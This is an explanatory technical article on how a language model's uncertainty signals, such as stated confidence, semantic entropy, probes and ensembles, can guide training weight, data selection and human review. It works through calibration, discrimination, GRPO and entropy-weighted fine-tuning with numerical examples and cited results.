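# Using a model's own uncertainty to decide how hard to train or oversee it

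## What it means to let a model's uncertainty set the effort

Uncertainty-guided training and oversight methods use an estimate of how unsure a model is about an output to decide how much work to put into that output. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, and staff can check only 100 answers. If they pick the 100 at random, they can expect to find about 30 errors. If each answer comes with a confidence score that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong, they should find more by checking the 100 answers with the lowest scores. With a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, they would find 100 errors and leave the other 200 unchecked.

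An uncertainty signal here means any number that people use as a measure of how unsure a model is about an output. It might be the model's stated confidence, which is the probability, in words or digits, that the model gives of being right when asked. It might also be how much several of the model's answers to the same question disagree.

### Signal, rule and effort

Every such scheme has a signal, a rule that turns the signal into a decision, and an effort that the rule controls. In the example, the rule is "check the 100 answers with the lowest confidence" and the effort is staff time. The idea is older than language models. In active learning, a developer pays for labels one example at a time, and the most common rule is uncertainty sampling. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes this rule, under which the developer buys a label for the unlabelled example on which the classifier is least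 confident.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, survey newer schemes and list, for each, the signal and the mechanism that it drives. One of their examples is a method for writing code called UnCert-CoT. At the start of a new line it can measure entropy, which is a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is and equals zero when one outcome is certain. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the model reasons step by step before it writes the line; otherwise it writes the line directly. The effort in that case is computing time. The efforts that matter most for training and oversight are these:

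| Effort | What it is | A rule that could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization | Any device that keeps training from changing a model too much or fitting its examples too closely | Hold the model closer to its starting point where the reward is unreliable |
| Data augmentation | Adding altered or newly generated examples to the training set | Generate more examples on topics where the model is unsure |
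| Update size | How far one example moves the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts | Give unsure examples more weight, or less |
| Human review | A person checks an output before anyone relies on it | Send the least certain outputs to a reviewer |
| Red-teaming | Testers search deliberately for inputs that make the model fail | Begin with topics where uncertainty is high |

The row on update size includes both "more" and "less" because researchers disagree about how much a model should learn from examples it is unsure about. The model may have much to learn from such an example, or the example's label may be wrong. *KA2L* (2026) takes the first view. It selects training data that the model does not yet know and generates more examples like it, aiming to match the results of a full dataset with about half the annotation and computing budget.

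Effort can also go into measuring a model instead of improving it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses semantic entropy to choose which outputs to label, with a budget of 70 labels per benchmark. Semantic entropy is calculated over the meanings of several sampled answers instead of their wording. This method estimated the model's performance with smaller errors than labeling 70 outputs chosen at random.

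### Whose uncertainty

The designer also has to decide which model's uncertainty to use. The stated confidence of the model that produced the output is easy to collect, but it is biased toward the model's own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the confidence that models give to an answer when it appears as their own and when it appears as a user's. In one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

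A second candidate is the reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores outputs during reinforcement learning. Its uncertainty is about how good people would judge a response to be, and it can be high even when the main model produces that response confidently. Zhang and colleagues describe reward models that output a range of plausible scores instead of a single score, so that training can discount a high score that comes with a wide range.

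The signal can also come from a second model that reads the first model's outputs or stands in for it. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a surrogate that takes little compute to run. The surrogate receives labelled examples in its prompt once, stays fixed after that, and selects which of a larger model's outputs people should label. A second model is worth adding mainly because it can be uncertain where the first is confident. But Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that several models may all give the same incorrect answer, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

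Finally, a statistical model can predict failures directly, from the question or from the main model's internal activity. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small predictive model of prompts to guide the training of a large one. Predictors like this should be compared with a simple baseline. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models, before the models began answering, to predict whether their sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the classifiers beat chance from very early layers. But in 9 of 11 such tests, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the one using internal activity at that depth. A predictor trained on internal activity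 may therefore have learned only which questions look hard, and nothing about the model's state.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data or knowledge would reduce. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English text that is then given text in a language with few written resources. Training it on more text in that language would help. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data or knowledge is added. The standard example, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses, is a fair coin flip, where no amount of training can make a prediction of heads more than 50% likely to be right.

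A language model may give five different answers because it lacks a fact, or because the question is ambiguous and has five good answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes the second case. The two causes are easy to confuse because disagreement among samples looks much the same in both, but they call for different responses. More training examples can supply a missing fact but can't clarify an ambiguous question, which a reviewer could resolve by asking the user what they meant.

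The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is partly a matter of convention. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its landing better than chance, so what counts as irreducible depends on what the analysis leaves out. For a working scheme, the useful test is whether the available effort, such as data, training or a reviewer's time, could reduce the uncertainty that the signal measures.

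### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the model from the opening example gives 70% confidence to every one of its 1,000 answers and gets 700 right. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level. But its confidence can't help the staff choose which answers to check, because all 1,000 tie. They are back to picking at random and finding about 30 errors. The model's confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to rank wrong answers as less certain than right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant confidence of 60%.

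A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, and *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) stresses that neither property implies the other. Suppose a model gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Staff who check the 100 answers with the lowest numbers will find 100 errors, but a rule that sends everything below 90% to a reviewer will send nothing. A rule that only ranks outputs needs discrimination, while a rule with a fixed cut-off also needs calibration. Rudner and Toner give a medical example of why calibration matters. A doctor would treat a patient whose eye scan indicates a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one at 30%, but can do so sensibly only if the percentages are accurate. Some papers, including *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026),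 use "calibration" for what this text calls discrimination.

In measurements on real models, the better-calibrated signal is not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. After conversion to a probability scale, stated confidence missed the actual accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, while agreement among ten sampled answers missed by 7.0. Yet agreement was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence was well calibrated because it stayed near the overall average, much as a forecaster can be well calibrated by predicting the usual chance of rain every day. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. However, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026)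 found the same general pattern, with the best-calibrated methods not always the best at identifying right answers.

It also matters when the model reports its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its confidence on mathematics problems both before and after solving them. Its discrimination was 0.50 before and 0.79 after, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A scheme that uses the early report to avoid generating an answer may therefore be relying on a signal no better than chance.

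When discrimination is weak, filtering out wrong answers also removes many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and ranks its answers at 0.71 on the same scale, a level typical of published results. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding uncertain answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. A review scheme would send those right answers to reviewers.

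### The training methods that these schemes modify

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The methods below come afterwards, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers them in detail.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of whole answers, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons. The language model then generates its own answers and becomes more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program (Verma, *What Broke & Why*, 2026). *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) explains that in mathematics the program checks the final answer against the known correct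 one. In coding, it may run a test.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this last kind of training. It samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The amount by which an answer beats or misses that average is its advantage, which for answer *i* with reward *r* is

advantage*ᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

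Suppose a model produces eight answers to a problem. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely relative to the wrong ones. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the verifier's verdicts.

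Both kinds of reinforcement learning often include a KL penalty, which lowers the objective in proportion to the KL divergence. This divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a saved reference copy, often the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF includes the penalty because a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty, and an uncertainty signal could set that coefficient.

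### Two difficulties

A scheme that directs effort only to outputs with high uncertainty misses confident errors, which are wrong outputs to which the uncertainty signal assigns high confidence. Suppose 40 of the 300 errors in the opening example carry 99% confidence. Staff who start with the least certain answers will not reach those 40 until they have checked nearly everything else. GRPO has a similar blind spot, because the group comparison provides no correction when a model gives the same wrong answer eight times.

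Confident errors can be common. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) collected 17,420 judgments in which 13 models, mostly small ones, assessed their own work and reported a confidence from 0 to 1. On average, confidence was only 0.005 higher when the judgment was correct than when it was wrong, and in 21 of 52 model-dataset pairs it was higher when the judgment was wrong. In cases where three outside judges all agreed about the truth, 38% of the judgments made with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong.

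One cause of confident errors is unfamiliar input. Rudner and Toner describe a program that reads handwritten digits and is given a page with a squashed bug on it. Its scores for the ten digits must add up to one, so it cannot report that the mark is not a digit. Other confident errors are false beliefs, which Yona and colleagues think only more knowledge can remove. Finding either kind requires checks that are not limited to uncertain answers, such as audits of high-confidence ones.

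The other difficulty is that training can change the signal. This can be a side effect, as when fine-tuning for a new task shifts a model's confidence more than its accuracy, or a direct result of rewarding the signal during training. Lambert connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Zhang and colleagues report that rewarding a model for confidence alone has improved its reasoning in some experiments, but they warn that poorly calibrated confidence can reinforce errors. A model can lower its entropy by settling on any answer, and a reward for low entropy is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

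The two difficulties make each other worse. Suppose a developer trains harder on answers below 80% confidence, and one round of training raises the model's confidence in a set of wrong answers from 60% to 90% without correcting them. Those answers then get no extra training in the next round, and a reviewer who uses the same cut-off never sees them.

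## Choosing an uncertainty signal and testing it

The signals a developer can use depend first on their access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors of wrong answers on 17 datasets and groups the detectors by the access they require. Some need only the model's text. Others need the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, or its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an output. Commercial services typically hide the token probabilities, so their customers often have only text to work with (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*).

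| Signal | Extra cost | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about meaning |
| Agreement between samples | Several more full answers | Text | High when the model repeats a wrong answer |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers, plus comparisons of their meaning | Text, in its simplest version | Low when the model repeats a wrong answer; sensitive to grouping mistakes |
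| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text | Bunches at a few high values |
| Probe (a classifier trained on internal activations) | Labelled answers and training, then almost none | Internal activations | Can fail on unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Ensemble (several separately trained models) | Often 5 to 10 models to train and run | Control of training | Members can be too alike to disagree |

The comparisons below measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. As earlier, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

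### Token probability and entropy

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it produced gives the probability of the whole answer. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, that is 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products even when every token is likely, so developers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.71 here. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this correction has had some success in experiments but little theoretical justification. A developer can also compute the entropy of the next-token distribution.

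These signals take almost no extra computation once the model has generated an answer, but they are sensitive to wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which makes each wording look uncertain.

A method called P(True) measures confidence by asking the model whether its answer is correct and reading the probability of the token for "true". Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used a version that adds about 20 tokens of prompt and one generated token to each answer. P(True) requires access to token probabilities.

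### Agreement and semantic entropy

Sampling the same question several times gives a signal that needs only text. For *K* samples,

agreement = (number of samples that give the most common answer) / *K*.

If seven of eight samples give the same answer, agreement is 0.875. Agreement works well for numbers and multiple-choice options, where a program can easily tell whether two answers match. Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

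Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy in three steps. They sample several answers, ten in their main experiments. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Finally, they compute the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, which needs no token probabilities, the probability *pᵢ* of group *i* is its share of the samples:

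semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Suppose that seven of eight sampled answers share one meaning and the eighth has another. The groups have probabilities 7/8 and 1/8, and

−(7/8 × ln 7/8) − (1/8 × ln 1/8) = 0.117 + 0.260 = 0.38.

If all eight answers differ in meaning, there are eight groups with probability 1/8 each, and

−8 × (1/8 × ln 1/8) = ln 8 = 2.08,

which is the maximum for eight samples. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by this maximum, which puts the two cases at 0.18 and 1. Eight answers with one meaning would score zero. None of these values depends on which answers are right, so seven samples that repeat a common misconception score the same 0.38 as seven correct ones.

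Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which is computed over wordings. Some failures came from the step that groups answers by meaning. For example, when asked for the start date of a broadcaster's digital service, a model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

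Later comparisons are less favourable. On question answering, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66 for semantic entropy on four models. They used five samples instead of ten, newer models and a wider mix of questions, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The best signal can also differ between models. On a set of hard factual questions, Tao and colleagues found that a semantic measure scored 0.82 against 0.71 for stated confidence on gpt-oss-20b, but 0.67 against 0.84 on GPT-5 nano. Developers can therefore use a published ranking to draw up a shortlist, but they still have to test the candidates on the model in question.

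The signal also depends on the sampling settings. Raising the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, produces more disagreement between samples from the same model. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* fitted a single temperature to a calibration set for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This improved both the calibration and the discrimination of confidence measures based on meaning.

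Longer texts need more steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the semantic entropy over each claim's questions. The amount of computation grows with the number of claims.

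### Stated confidence

When a developer has only a model's text, asking for a confidence number from 0 to 100 takes the least compute, but models use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. Because those answers all have the same score, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. In every model tested, a scale from 0 to 20 carried modestly more information about correctness than the usual 0 to 100.

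Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated.

How a model is asked to express its uncertainty also matters. Tao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. When they told the model to hedge if it was unsure and used a small trained model to convert phrases such as "probably" into numbers, the AUROC rose to 0.82. Without the instruction to hedge, it was 0.62.

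Stated confidence and agreement can also work together. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer, then took the midpoint between that average and agreement. With two samples, this combination beat either signal alone with eight:

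| Subject area | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Other sciences | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Using fewer samples saves a lot of computation because a reasoning model produces long working for each one. Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence is a sensible starting point for anyone who can see only the model's text output. But both signals can fail together, as when a model gives the same wrong answer twice and states 95% confidence each time.

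### Probes and ensembles

To build a probe, a developer collects answers, labels them right or wrong, records the model's activations for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Li and colleagues found that probes had the highest peak scores but varied widely. A probe called SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on a tool-use task across four models, but between 0.57 and 0.67 on summarization. CCS, another method with the same access to activations, never exceeded 0.55 on the tool-use task.

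The high scores come from favourable conditions, because Li and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on separate parts of the same datasets. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a classifier on activations, and it performed worse on questions from a different dataset. Anyone who trains a probe should therefore test it on a kind of question missing from its training data.

Probes can also reduce the compute needed to measure uncertainty. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from activations, which removes the need to sample several answers when the probe is in use. Because the probe is trained to match semantic entropy, it isn't trained to flag the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. Probes trained on correctness labels might catch some of these confident errors.

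An ensemble is the only candidate here that comes with a standard way of separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, give the usual formulas:

total uncertainty = entropy of the members' average prediction

aleatoric uncertainty = average of the members' own entropies

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

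If two models judging whether a statement is true both give a probability of 0.5, total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 0.69, so epistemic uncertainty is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, their average is still 0.5 and total uncertainty is 0.69, but each model's entropy is 0.33, which leaves 0.37 of epistemic uncertainty. The formulas treat disagreement between models as missing knowledge and doubt shared by all the models as a property of the question.

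Researchers dispute how cleanly this separation works in large networks, and Rosso and colleagues cite work in which the members of large ensembles became too similar and the ensemble overconfident. Training five to ten full language models is also too expensive for most developers, though ensembles are more affordable for smaller models, such as some reward models. Rosso and colleagues tried an approximation that takes less compute on Phi-2, a small pretrained language model. Its uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used, so a developer could not have used it to decide whether more data was needed.

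### Measures for thresholds and for budgets

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. It sorts outputs into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − accuracy in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *N* is the total.

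In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to resolve them. It resolved 9 of the 87 conjectures that remained after exclusions.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Share resolved |
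|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The lowest band adds 42/87 × (0.525 − 0.048) = 0.23 to the total, and the five bands together give an ECE of 0.51. On average, the stated probabilities were about 51 percentage points too high.

ECE depends on the choice of bins and becomes unreliable when most answers share two or three confidence values, leaving most bins empty. Many papers therefore add the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Five scored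 worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% every time. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, so it can't replace a separate check of calibration.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers).

For the conjectures, "right" means resolved, so the 9 resolved and 78 unresolved conjectures form 9 × 78 = 702 pairs. AUROC was 0.71, so the probabilities ranked the problems usefully even though they were badly inflated. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated 0.75 or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for 17 problems would have done well to choose the 17 rated highest. But with so few successes, one more or one fewer among those 17 would noticeably change the advantage.

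Finally, the risk–coverage curve shows what happens when a scheme accepts only confident outputs. For a threshold *t*,

coverage(*t*) = outputs with confidence of at least *t* / all outputs

risk(*t*) = wrong outputs with confidence of at least *t* / outputs with confidence of at least *t*.

Plotting risk against coverage for every *t* gives the curve. If a scheme accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and 70 of those are wrong, coverage is 70% and risk is 10%. Which of two signals is better can depend on the coverage. In the biography experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the remaining claims were most accurate with semantic entropy until the scheme had rejected 20% of all claims, after which P(True) did slightly better. A developer should therefore compare signals at the coverage they expect to use.

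For a fixed budget, such as 100 reviews a day, AUROC summarizes how well the signal ranks wrong answers above right ones, and the risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted answers at that budget. If costs set the threshold, the confidence values must also be calibrated. Suppose a review costs $1 and always catches an error, and an accepted error costs $20. Review is then worth its cost whenever the chance of error is above 5%, so the rule should accept answers with at least 95% confidence. If a model's confidence is 98% on every answer but only 82% are right, the rule accepts them all. Over 1,000 answers, the 180 errors would cost $3,600, while reviewing everything would have cost $1,000.

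### Several answers to the same question

These measures usually pool answers to different questions, so a signal can do well on them just by recognizing hard questions. In a thought experiment from Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and it gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 confidence and every answer to a hard one 0.05. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC is 0.95. But the signal can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both get the same confidence.

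Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They sampled 30 answers per question from nine models on four datasets and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by confidence. To measure what matters for this vote, they took pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the right answer had higher confidence. Asking the model to give its confidence as 0 or 1 produced the best-calibrated signal after rescaling, with an ECE of 0.005, but the right answer had higher confidence in only 52% of pairs. P(True) had an ECE of 0.030, and the right answer had higher confidence in 62% of pairs. When the vote used ten samples, P(True) reduced the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by 46%, compared with 10% for the 0-or-1 signal.

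Zhang and colleagues describe this as a tension between usefulness for local decisions and overall calibration. Which one matters depends on the scheme. A review queue compares outputs from different questions, so a signal that tracks question difficulty is useful. GRPO compares several answers to one prompt, so a signal that weights answers within a group needs to separate right answers from wrong ones for that prompt. Even P(True), at 62%, is a weak guide for this.

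### Whether models act on their own confidence

A developer might also let the model decide when to decline a question. That works only if the decision depends on the model's confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in a four-phase experiment.

In the first phase, models had to choose one of four options for each of 1,000 factual questions. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the options and separately asked the models to state their confidence. The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty or features of the question's wording. The model was equally likely to answer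 or abstain at about 77% confidence.

The third phase was an intervention on Gemma 3 27B. Using only questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers averaged its activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the activations on 500 other questions should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence. The model abstained on 28% of questions without the intervention, 66.5% at the strongest setting for lowering confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting for raising it.

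A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The swing from 66.5% to 7.0% is better evidence than this breakdown. The analysis measured the confidence shift partly by the probability of the abstain option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable, so the supposed cause overlaps with the outcome. The model's tendency to abstain also differed between the high- and low-confidence questions, so the added pattern may have partly affected abstention directly.

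In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to abstain below a given confidence. The models abstained more at higher thresholds but did not apply them literally. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, an instructed threshold of only about 46% was enough to make it abstain half the time. In the second phase, it also gave up many correct answers for a small gain in accuracy. It had been right on 63.7% of questions when it had to answer. Once it could abstain, it correctly answered only 30.0% of all questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose only to 69.1%. The models are older and the questions were multiple-choice, so current systems may behave differently. Still, a developer who needs a particular threshold should record the model's confidence and apply the threshold in separate software.

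### An acceptance test

Before relying on a signal, a developer should test it on real inputs from the intended use that played no part in choosing or adjusting it. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 questions to calibrate confidence and a different 1,000 for the experiment. The test should use the same model version, prompt, temperature and number of samples as the working system. Someone also has to check the labels. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to mark answers as right or wrong, and mistakes in its marking would distort every score.

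The test set must contain enough errors to estimate AUROC precisely. With 20 errors among 200 answers, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1. With 100 errors among 1,000 answers, the margin is about half that. If the model errs on 2% of outputs, finding 100 errors requires labelling about 5,000 outputs. In experiments by Del and colleagues, the AUROC of stated confidence had a standard deviation of 0.08 on a set of 60 competition problems, ten times the figure for 1,132 chemistry questions.

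The developer should also break down the results by subject, language, type of task and any other group that matters in use, because an average can hide a group in which the signal fails. Del and colleagues tested a two-sample combination whose AUROC was 0.87 in engineering and 0.65 in law. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without special access to the facts. Overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another can partly cancel in an overall figure. Each group needs enough errors to test the signal, and a group with too few should go to full review until there are more data. The developer should set the pass marks before seeing the results and repeat the test after any fine-tuning, which can shift the signal.

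## Setting how strongly each example changes the model

A signal that has passed its test can set how much each training example changes the model. Most such methods multiply an example's loss, the quantity that training reduces, by a weight. A weight of 1 leaves ordinary training unchanged, while a weight of 0.5 halves the example's contribution to the update of the model's parameters.

Some published methods lower this weight where the model is unsure, and others raise it. Suppose a model gives eight different answers to a mathematics problem and one is right. That answer might be a lucky guess after bad reasoning, in which case rewarding it reinforces the bad reasoning. Or it might be an early success with a method the model has nearly learned, which would make it one of the most useful examples in the batch. Uncertainty is high in both cases, so whether to lower or raise the weight depends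 on how far the developer can trust the label or reward.

### Softer targets for uncertain examples

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the target assigns a probability of 1 to the next token of the example answer. Label smoothing moves some of that probability to other tokens. With a smoothing value of 0.1, the example's token gets roughly 0.9 and the other tokens share the rest, so training stops raising that token's probability once it reaches about 0.9.

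*Uncertainty Aware Learning for Language Model Alignment* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets the smoothing value separately for each example. GPT-4 rated how uncertain each example was, and a linear rule turned the rating into a smoothing value of at most 0.99, with the average over the dataset held fixed. A mathematics problem with one correct answer would keep a firm target, while an open-ended conversation would get a soft one. The method therefore trains less on more uncertain examples.

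On a set of 6,000 examples, the method raised the average score of Llama-2-7B on four benchmarks to 69.5, compared with 65.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's ratings with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, computed by the model in training, the score was only 66.5. One possible reason is that GPT-4's rating mostly reflects how many good answers an example allows, while the smaller model's perplexity also rises when that model lacks knowledge. Softening the target makes sense when there are many good answers, but it slows learning when the model lacks knowledge. In a test on about 1,000 examples, giving every example the same smoothing value lowered the average slightly, from 64.9 to 64.3.

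### Weighting each token by entropy

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often damages a model's other abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the damage to tokens it calls confident conflicts. At these tokens the model has low entropy because it strongly favours a different token from the one in the training example, to which it gives a low probability. Ordinary training makes large changes to the parameters to overcome this preference, and those changes can disturb other things the model has learned.

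To test this explanation, Diao and colleagues ignored the loss on every token that fell in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. Forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks. They then replaced the cut-off with a continuous weight:

loss = −Σ *w_t* ln *p_t*, with *w_t* = entropy of the 20 most probable tokens / ln 20,

where *p_t* is the probability that the model gives to the example's token at position *t*. Dividing by ln 20, the largest possible entropy for 20 tokens, keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Using 20 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary saves memory and loses almost nothing, since the result has a correlation of 0.999 with the exact entropy.

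Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.97 to one word and spreads the other 0.03 evenly over 19 more, one of which is the example's word. The entropy is

−(0.97 × ln 0.97) − (0.03 × ln 0.00158) = 0.030 + 0.194 = 0.223,

and dividing by ln 20, or 3.00, gives a weight of 0.07. The example's word has a probability of 0.00158, so its ordinary loss is 6.45 and its weighted loss is 0.48. If all 20 words were equally likely, the ordinary loss would be only 3.00, but the weight would be 1 and the loss would stay at 3.00. Without the weight, the confident conflict has about twice the loss of the uncertain token. With it, the conflict has about a sixth.

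For the main experiments, Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 19,000 mathematics answers written by a much larger model, keeping only correct answers. The general score is the average across three benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | General | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 68.3 | 81.1 | |
| | Standard | 69.4 | 76.5 | −4.6 |
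| | Entropy-weighted | 69.3 | 80.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 43.8 | 84.8 | |
| | Standard | 66.5 | 81.6 | −3.2 |
| | Entropy-weighted | 65.5 | 83.7 | −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B-0414 | None | 34.5 | 76.6 | |
| | Standard | 40.1 | 70.6 | −6.0 |
| | Entropy-weighted | 39.4 | 72.7 | −3.9 |

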